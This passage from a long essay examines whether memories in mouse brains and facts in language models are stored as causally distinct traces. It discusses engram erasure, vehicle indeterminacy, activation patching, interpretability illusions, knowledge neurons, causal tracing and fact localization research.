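The researchers erased one memory without the other in two ways. In one, they let the mice recall a memory and then injected two drugs into the amygdala. Anisomycin blocks the making of new proteins, which a recalled memory needs to become stable again, and tat-beclin makes cells break down some of their own parts. The mice lost the recalled memory and kept the other.

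The other method used light. The researchers had tagged only the cells that were active during training with the 7 kHz tone. They sent 900 brief flashes, one per second, to the endings of these cells in the amygdala, which weakened their connections (synapses) to other neurons. The mice stopped freezing at the 7 kHz tone but still froze at the 2 kHz tone. Likewise, strengthening the synapses for one memory affected recall of only that memory.

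Since a mouse that doesn't freeze may still have a memory that it can't retrieve, Abdou and colleagues also tried to revive an erased memory. Anisomycin alone removed the memory only partly, and stimulating the tagged inputs to the amygdala still made the mice freeze. After both drugs, the same stimulation didn't make them freeze. This is good evidence that the two drugs together removed the memory from that circuit, although the groups were small. One erasure experiment had ten mice in each group, and the cell counts used four.

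The memories pass the test of selective change, but they do so because they use different synapses. They share cells but few synapses, which are the brain's closest equivalent to connection weights. Similarly, items stored in the two-weight network under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) share an output unit but no weights.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that researchers can remove one of two memories stored in the same synapses. Tones of 2 kHz and 7 kHz are almost two octaves apart. Two very similar tones would be a harder test, since many of the same auditory neurons would probably respond to both.

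The result also does little to counter Robins's objection. If a mouse were trained with the 7 kHz tone on two different days, both sessions would probably strengthen many of the same synapses, and weakening those synapses would remove the effects of both. Freezing shows that the mouse associates a tone with danger, but not that it remembers a particular session.

### Support and complications

Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues had already found similar selectivity in motor learning. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* describes how they trained mice to stay on a rotating rod and labelled the synapses that the training strengthened. When they disrupted these synapses with light, the mice lost the skill but performed as well as before on a different task they had learned earlier. They targeted the strengthened synapses directly, whereas Abdou and colleagues targeted the endings of tagged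 cells.

The difference matters because a cell's endings may include synapses that learning never changed. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* points out that earlier experiments that used light to erase memories lacked evidence that the light weakened only the synapses storing them. In the experiment with two tones, the survival of the 2 kHz memory shows that the treatment spared enough of that memory's synapses to preserve it, but not that every weakened synapse had helped to store the other memory.

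Which synapses store a memory may also depend on what happens just after learning. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, researchers weakened chosen synapses in the amygdala after fear training. This impaired the memory when done 30 minutes or a day later, but not when done five minutes later. After the five-minute treatment, the memory no longer depended preferentially on the treated cells. Two animals could therefore learn the same thing and store it in different synapses, so any kind that includes both memories would have to be defined by something more general than a particular set of synapses.

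The synapses active during an experience also don't fully determine whether it leaves a memory. Faress (2023), in *Non-Hebbian plasticity transforms transient experiences into lasting memories*, paired a mild shock with stimulation of one input to the amygdala, but the pairing was too weak for the mice to form a detectable memory. Strengthening the same input turned this experience into a lasting memory, even when done 24 hours later. Strengthening an independent input had the same effect if done within minutes of the pairing, but not 24 hours later. Martin and Deutscher could still say that the original experience helped produce the trace, but in this case the trace's causal history also includes a separate event at other synapses.

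Memories may also become less specific as they age. The review *Optogenetics* describes work by Denny and colleagues, who found that mice that returned to the place where their cells had been tagged reactivated more of those cells than mice that entered a new place. This difference disappeared over time, which would be hard to explain if each event kept its own unchanging set of cells. The finding doesn't show that the cells' synapses store memories in superposition.

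### Have neuroscientists found the vehicles?

*Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a 2026 review, treats engram experiments as direct evidence that discrete populations of neurons encode specific memories. Mace argues in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that researchers don't yet know what the vehicles of memories are. Some models identify the engram with molecules, others with synapses and others with groups of neurons.

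One difficulty, which she calls vehicle indefinity, is deciding where a vehicle begins and ends. Suppose one laboratory tags 100 cells for a memory and another, with a more sensitive method, tags 120. The larger group might be a better estimate of the same vehicle, or it might be a different vehicle. Researchers often draw the boundary according to what their tools can detect or change, so they have no independent reason to think the boundary matters to the brain.

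Mace calls the other difficulty vehicle disjunctivism. Even with clear boundaries, researchers would have to decide which of several things that change together carries the memory's content. Weakening a synapse, for example, also alters molecules within it and the way groups of neurons affect one another. Describing a group more coarsely, such as by the percentage of cells active in a region, could make it easier to recognize in another animal, but it would not show whether the group, its synapses or its molecules carry the content.

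In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues against philosophers such as Shea and Egan, who in different ways treat vehicles as real. Realists rely on scientists being able to identify the same pattern of neural activity in different systems, but she argues that it is unclear what should count as the same pattern. She recommends pragmatism about vehicles, which means judging a choice of vehicle by how useful it is for research.

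Her argument leaves intact the evidence for selective change in the two-tone experiment, because the mice lost one fear and kept the other regardless of whether the true vehicles are synapses, molecules or groups of cells. It is a bigger problem for the claim that each memory has a separate location, which requires knowing where each vehicle ends. Abdou and colleagues conclude that changes at specific synapses preserve the identity of each memory, but their drugs and light may also have changed other candidate vehicles.

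Mace describes the indeterminacy as a limit on what researchers know, not as proof that brains have no definite vehicles. The indeterminacy therefore doesn't establish that memories lack separate traces, just as failing to find 16 separate states in Network A didn't establish that it had none. In replies to readers, she accepts that causal organization provides much of the real explanation in this research, and that one could restate her worries as problems in identifying causal structure. Researchers therefore don't need to agree on what a vehicle is before they investigate whether one memory acts without another.

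## What makes a stored content causally distinct

### One cause for many answers

Philosophers can define a distinct content by what it causes, without first deciding where the physical structure that carries it begins and ends. Martin Davies did this in 1989 for tacit knowledge, which guides what people do although they can't state it. On his account, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single inner state is the common cause of all the transitions from input to output that fit the rule.

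Suppose two devices correctly read aloud the syllables "ba", "be" and "bo". The first has one part that produces the sound for "b" and other parts for the vowels. The second plays a separate recording for each syllable. Only the first stores the rule for "b", because one part helps to cause every pronunciation that fits the rule. If that part breaks, the device gets all three syllables wrong, whereas damage to one of the second device's recordings affects only one syllable.

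The criterion also extends to single facts. Someone who believes that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* can name the book's author, name one of Woolf's books, and infer that a woman wrote the book. If one state helps cause all these answers and doesn't contribute equally to answers about other things, there is good reason to call that state the belief.

Superposed networks tend to fail this test because the same weights help cause too many different answers. In the two-weight network, one weight vector helps cause every answer, so it doesn't correspond to any particular item. But a superposed network can still pass. In O'Brien and Opie's three-color network, one fan-in seems to help cause the right answer for every red card. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether it has such a cause, and they now have a standard method for doing so.

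### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compares a network with a simpler algorithm that might explain its behavior. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

One example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. It may first compute x + y, store the result at some location L in its hidden layers, and then add z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6. They also run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. Then they repeat the first run, replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones. If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

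One successful swap proves little, because L could hold a different partial sum and still produce 12. A swap from (4, 0, 9) distinguishes between the partial sums L could hold.

| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted result, known as interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this figure to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

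Swaps can reveal more than probes because a swap tests what the network does with its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a value from those activations. It might be able to read z from the activations at L because they correlate with z, even if the network never uses L to get z.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the hardest test right, and an older type of network got 46%. Using swaps, the researchers found that BERT partly followed the structure of the algorithm that generated the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the older network.

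### Directions instead of separate units

These early swaps replaced whole groups of units, so they could succeed only if different values occupied different units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, removed this requirement. They illustrate the problem with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden units compute:

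h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. When p is 0 and q is 1, h1 and h2 are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". When both inputs are 1, h1 and h2 are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true".

Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first run leaves the answer "false", because the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If that unit held p, the answer should have changed to "true". But the quantity 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals p for every input, apart from rounding. Replacing only this quantity changes both units, to 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer becomes "true". Similarly, −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 equals q. These two directions in activation space are at right angles, so researchers can change p without changing q.

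Both units help carry both values, so neither value has a separate location, yet each can have its own effect on the answer. The values are like items stored under perpendicular keys in this respect, except that p and q are temporary activations.

In larger networks, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find them with distributed alignment search. This method uses gradient descent to rotate the activation space until swaps along certain directions have the effects the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that the method reserves another subspace for activity that has no effect on the behavior.

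The search reached 100% accuracy on a network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, with the objects either the same in both pairs or different in both. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But in the language model, the directions that seemed to hold the entailment relation turned out to hold the identities of the two words, from which the relation follows. A perfect score can therefore leave it unclear what content a state has.

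### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

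In the adding network, L meets the information condition if its activations vary with x + y, and the use condition if the later layers use those activations. L misrepresents the sum if it holds 8 when x is 4 and y is 5, which makes the final answer one too low. Harding imagines a model that misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if the model can misrepresent a word.

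*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third as a test. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include the possibility of error. I think the third condition is still useful here because it addresses Stich's question about when a network misrepresents something it has learned.

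But Harding's conditions apply to activation patterns, and a stored content can be wrong in another way. Suppose a model's weights store the falsehood that George Eliot wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The model could correctly represent every word of a question about who wrote the book and still name the wrong author. Examining how the model represents the question wouldn't reveal the error, because the error is in what the model learned.

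### Swaps that open unused pathways

A swap can have the predicted effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number using three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 take the value of the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. The input therefore reaches the output only through unit 3, and unit 1 has no effect.

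The units are at (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and at (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Copying unit 3 from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If researchers instead make the swap along the direction midway between units 1 and 2, it adds 2 to each, because unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs and unit 2 doesn't differ at all. The units move to (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, but the change comes through unit 2, which is inactive for every real input.

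Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and it does so partly by computing whether the repeated name came first or second. Replacing that result with the one from a sentence with the names reversed should shift the model toward "John". They measured this shift on a scale where 0% means no change and 100% means that, on average, the model no longer favors "Mary".

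| What was swapped | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of one MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after the same block | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero, so it has no effect by itself. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway and that the residual-stream direction is faithful to how the model works.

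In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also reject the word "illusion". They see such cases as facts about the network's geometry and say the copying network can be described as computing x − x + x.

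This description fits the numbers exactly. The three-unit space has three perpendicular directions: the one midway between units 1 and 2, the one that raises unit 1 while lowering unit 2, and unit 3. Swapping along them changes the output by +4, −4 and +4 respectively. One can say either that unit 3 copies the input and the effects of the other two directions cancel, or that the first direction copies the input and the effects of the other two cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

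The two-weight network raised the same problem for selective activity, because the second item's two effects cancel when k1 is the cue. A swap can measure each effect, but it can't determine whether they are two active causes or none.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part would wrongly rule out unit 3, because only 20% of its effect would remain. However, their calculation doesn't restore the shortened direction to length 1. If it did, unit 3 would keep its whole effect, but so would the misleading direction, because the two would then be the same direction. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this small network, whether or not the length is restored.

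A better comparison is to swap the whole state at the same place, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) do in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one small language model judging a film review, swapping a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Much of this kind of excess comes from training the direction to have a large effect, and most of it disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect instead.

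By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect regardless of one's view on dormant pathways, since swapping the whole layer moved the answer slightly the wrong way. The residual stream result is much stronger. Wu and colleagues also found that the information about name order reaches the residual stream mainly through one attention layer. Swaps along a learned direction in that layer's whole output had the predicted result about 48% of the time, but swaps in any one of its parallel attention heads almost never did. The information therefore seems to have a distinct effect even though no single head is dedicated to it.

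Swaps can also miss real causes. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which disabling one component led others, normally inactive, to take over. Clouseau's spare belief about the hotel could have taken over from his belief about the train in the same way.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations and similar linear changes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. They proved that any algorithm then fits any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

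- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce any given output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof works because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. If no information is lost, the hidden state identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and return a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The match shows what the map can compute, and it can occur even if the network does nothing like the algorithm.

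Experiments gave similar results even when the last assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues applied nonlinear maps to untrained Pythia language models with random weights, using the task about Mary and John, and the maps reached 100% accuracy. In a 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's performance.

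Allowing only linear maps may not solve the problem, because it assumes that networks encode information linearly, which some evidence contradicts. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network. Another remedy is to test a map on new material. The nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that Makelov and colleagues should have used new material, because they trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can pass the test just by making the model return the second fact's answer.

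Neither remedy guarantees that only one algorithm will fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) call this kind of research "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for its variables in the network. Sutter and colleagues cite them for the finding that many algorithms can fit the same network. The researcher chooses the variables, as with the keys in the two-weight network, and a good fit doesn't rule out other choices.

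### Interventions on stored weights

All these swaps change activations during one run and leave the weights unchanged. They test selective activity for contents the network is currently processing. The adding network has stored whatever enables it to get 9 from 4 and 5, not the value 9 at location L.

Two adding networks could pass every swap and still store completely different things. One might use the same few weights to add any pair of digits, while the other might have a separate entry for each of the 100 pairs and write the answer at L. Swaps at L would give the same results in both, because they replace the sum after the network has computed it. Davies's criterion distinguishes the two, since only the first has a common cause for all 100 sums.

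Damage affects the stored structure itself, and neuropsychologists have long used it to find separate parts of the mind. Their best evidence is a double dissociation, in which one patient fails at one task but not another, and a second patient shows the reverse. According to LibreTexts, Martha Farah argued in 1994 that such cases don't prove the brain has a separate part for each task. She described three distributed networks that developed similarly selective deficits after local damage.

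Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that Farah had assumed her networks were distributed throughout. Some hidden units in their own network had fairly local roles, and they concluded from this that a double dissociation requires "some form of functional localization".

"Causally distinct" is a weak enough condition that stored contents can meet it even when every weight stores every item. Suppose the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) should both retrieve 1. The delta rule eventually reaches weights of about (0.71, 0.71). An answer counts as correct if it is above 0.5.

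| Damage | Answer to the first key | Answer to the second key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First weight removed | 0.43 (wrong) | 0.57 (right) |
| Second weight removed | 0.57 (right) | 0.43 (wrong) |

Damaging each of two weights in turn can produce a double dissociation even when both weights help to store both items, as long as each weight matters somewhat more to a different item. Networks can have local parts, as Medler and colleagues argue, but Farah is right that selective deficits don't show that each item has its own part.

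Precise changes to the weights have a related weakness. The original two-weight network answers 4.24 to the cue (1, 0), although it was never trained on that cue. Subtracting 4.24 from the first weight changes that answer to 0 and leaves the answer to (0, 1) at −1.41, so an "item" that was never stored passes the test of selective change. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so an edit can change a model's answer about a fact by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights stored that fact.

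An intervention would have to meet stricter conditions to show that a stored fact is causally distinct. Suppose researchers propose that one component of a model's weights stores the fact that Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. They should find the component without training it to have the effect they hope to see. Removing it should disrupt all the answers that depend on the fact, including answers to questions not used in the search, without affecting the model's knowledge of Woolf's other books. Removing it while the model calculates a square root should make no difference. The same search should find nothing for a fact that the model never learned.

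*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory of causal abstraction to interventions that alter the mechanism that sets a variable, as well as those that fix the variable's value. Changing a weight alters the mechanism that sets a unit's activation, so the theory seems to cover tests that change weights.

Some recent work attempts parts of this program. Since 2025, researchers have developed methods that split trained weights into components and switch them off on particular inputs. O'Neill and colleagues instead wrote invented facts into the model, so they knew exactly which traces to look for, but they lacked the comparison with unlearned statements needed to tie a trace to a particular fact.

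## Where transformers store facts

Claims about where a language model stores facts often combine the idea that recalling a fact depends on certain layers with the idea that each fact has its own weights. The first can be true without the second. If the two-weight network were one layer of a larger model, that layer would store both items, but each item would still depend on both weights. Much of the best-known evidence for localized facts concerns layers, so it doesn't show that each fact has its own weights.

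### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each of these layers as a memory. In their description, each neuron in the middle of the layer has a key, which is its row of weights in the first matrix, and a value, which is its vector in the second. The neuron becomes active when the input resembles its key, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description.

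Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They picked 160 neurons at random and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training texts that most activated each one. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

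Such patterns are much broader than single facts. The neurons also worked in large groups, with a typical input activating 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the whole layer scored highest was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron's value.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and raised one neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value. At each step, they measured how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to that neuron, and combined the results into a score. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact.

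Dai and colleagues identified about four neurons per fact in BERT. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The count of four is weak evidence about BERT, though, because they adjusted their selection threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five neurons.

Facts also share neurons. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Dai and colleagues describe the second figure as almost none, but at that rate a fact would have 90 overlaps with 1,000 facts that have other relations, or about 22 for each of its four neurons. A neuron can therefore matter a lot to one fact and still help with many others.

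In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons changed the probabilities but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They say the theory that such neurons store facts is an oversimplification, because the final answer also depends on the rest of the model.

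### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. *Clean run*: the researchers give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all of its activations, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. *Corrupted run*: they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
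3. *Restored run*: they repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer and one token they put back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The difference between the probabilities in the corrupted and restored runs measures how much the restored vector matters. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.41 in the restored run. Restoring that one vector then recovers 0.40 of the 0.89 that the noise removed.

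Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the embeddings of each fact's subject, then restored individual internal vectors to their original values to see which ones brought back the right answer. The noise lowered the probability of that answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name, and that attention layers later copy the information to the end of the prompt.

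Causal tracing provides good evidence that the MLP layers it identifies matter for recalling facts, but it doesn't show how their weights store each fact. Researchers usually restore several neighboring MLP layers together, such as five or ten. Even restoring one layer's output would recover the answer equally well whether each fact had its own neurons or all the facts shared every weight.

Geva and colleagues describe an MLP layer as a key-value memory in which each neuron is a slot with its own value, so each stored item has a separate place. Meng and colleagues also describe MLP layers as key-value memories, but they treat a layer's second matrix as an associative memory of the kind Kohonen described. In their account, the key is the activation pattern across all the neurons, so many facts can use the same weights.

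### New answers in unexpected layers

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing locates a fact is the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly. With Meng and colleagues' editing method, they wrote a false answer into one MLP layer at a time, trying nine different layers. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

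The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects. Tracing also placed many facts outside the range of layers that researchers usually edit.

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they look. Edits had an average success of over 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict among the other layers. An edit can also override the old answer without changing the layer that stores it. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so if layer 6 adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 17 can add 5 points to the score for "Paris" and change the answer. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of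 the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise added to the subject. On this task, tracing results did relate to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. A successful edit shows that a layer can store an answer, which is only weak evidence about where the model stored the original answer.

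### Neurons for people and places

Some neurons seem to have a specific function, though a broader one than storing a single fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to mentions of a particular person, place or other entity. For 99% of the 200 well-known entities they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate neuron was in the first six layers.

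Each candidate neuron was suppressed by reversing and amplifying its activation. Suppressing the candidate for Barack Obama lowered a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 candidates.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the entity's name with "X" and activated its neuron artificially. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably made the result look better than a fixed setting would. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families.

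Suppressing the model's Obama neuron affects facts about him in general, so that neuron can't store only whom he married. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to knowledge that other parts of the model may hold. So making a model forget only one person doesn't show that it stores each fact about that person separately.

Even entities don't always have their own neurons. Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the search used activations at the last token of the name, so the neurons may respond partly to the shared word. But meaning seems to matter too, because the same neuron was the best candidate for "Paris" in several languages.

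### Several routes to one answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes a common three-step account of recall. First, early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. MLP layers then add information about the named entity, and finally the last token of the prompt extracts the requested attribute. For the first step, the paper cites *Fact Finding*, a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how a model recalls which sports athletes play.

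Other positions in the prompt can also contribute, particularly when the relation comes after the name. Hochman and colleagues cite Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, who argued in 2024 that several mechanisms add up to produce one recall. In such a sum, no single contribution has to be enough to produce the answer. Nichani and colleagues' proof included a simple design of this kind, in which "Paris" scores highest because "France" and "capital" both add to its score.

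Hochman and colleagues studied the second step more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each model. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a small set of layers that had to process the name before the model could answer "German". They gave the layers outside this set activations from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

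The average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the researchers continued the search into later layers, they found a second path for about 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These second paths were longer and ended much later. In Llama, they ended at layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the first paths.

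They take this as evidence that a model stores each fact redundantly across several layers. But a layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact, because it may only put the name into a form that a later layer can use. Two paths may also share a layer that contains the crucial weights. Hochman and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether the model uses the later paths when nobody interferes with it.

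### One fact asked in different ways

A database that records the capital of France once gives the same answer however a user phrases the query. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way. They asked about the same facts in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements.

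One study followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. If every format draws on one store, a model that can retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the study counted a model as able to handle a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts in that format, so some failures may reflect a weak grasp of the format.

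A single store could also produce different results across question formats if some formats require less of it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models and found that the models could verify a fact before they could state it. When the researchers changed a fact, the models stated the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new one as correct. One set of scores could explain this without a second store. Suppose the old answer scores 3 and the new one scores 5. If the model states the highest-scoring answer but verifies any answer that scores above 2, it will state the new answer and accept both.

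Elhelo and colleagues found that only 40% to 90% of the facts a model had learned in a format where it must produce the answer also appeared on time in another format, excluding true-or-false statements. Differences in difficulty can't explain everything they found. If multiple-choice questions were only easier than open ones, a model that could answer the open question would always get the multiple-choice version right.

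Their second experiment looked for the weights involved, in two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion. The facts covered five relations, such as countries and their capitals, although the largest model was tested on only two. For each fact in each format, the researchers trained a mask, which selects MLP neurons and attention heads to switch off. Training favored small masks that met three conditions:

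- Switching off the selected components spoils the answer to that fact in that format.
- It leaves the same fact intact in other formats, and other facts intact in the same format.
- Copying the components' normal activations into a prompt that lacks the subject's name brings the answer back.

The researchers then tested the masks on wordings they had not used in training. The table gives the range across formats for two of the models.

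| Result | OLMo-2-7B, official languages | Gemma-2-27B, capitals and official languages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on the chosen fact and format | 29% to 89% | 10% to 93% |
| Change for the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format | at most 8% | at most 2% |
| Lost accuracy recovered by copying activations | 69% to 102% | 49% to 100% |

The masks for one fact shared no components because the researchers excluded any component that an earlier mask had selected. When they dropped this rule, the neuron masks still overlapped by only about 5%. Random selections from the same layers would overlap by 0.4%, so the formats seem to share a small core. Masks were also harder to separate for formats where the model chooses or judges an answer than for formats where it produces one.

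These results show that the weights a fact depends on can differ greatly from one format to another. They are weaker evidence that the model stores the fact once for each format. In the earlier network, the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both retrieve 1, so they can represent two wordings of the same question. Removing each weight spoils the answer to a different wording, so a search for masks would assign one weight to each wording, although both weights contribute to both answers. The table also reports losses in accuracy, which can hide smaller changes in probability, although training discouraged those too.

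The copied activations are also ambiguous, since they might supply the answer "Paris" or might only indicate to the rest of the model that the question is about France. Elhelo and colleagues accept that components outside a mask may also contribute to a fact.

They consider whether all formats might read from one shared store. Damaging that store should spoil the fact in every format, and damaging the mechanism that one format uses to read it should spoil every fact in that format. Neither happened. The results would still fit a shared store if each reading mechanism served only one fact in one format. They argue that such a mechanism would already encode which fact it serves, so the difference between storing and reading doesn't affect their conclusion. But a mechanism can encode which fact to retrieve without storing the fact, just as a library call number identifies a book without containing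 its text.

### Copies across layers and languages

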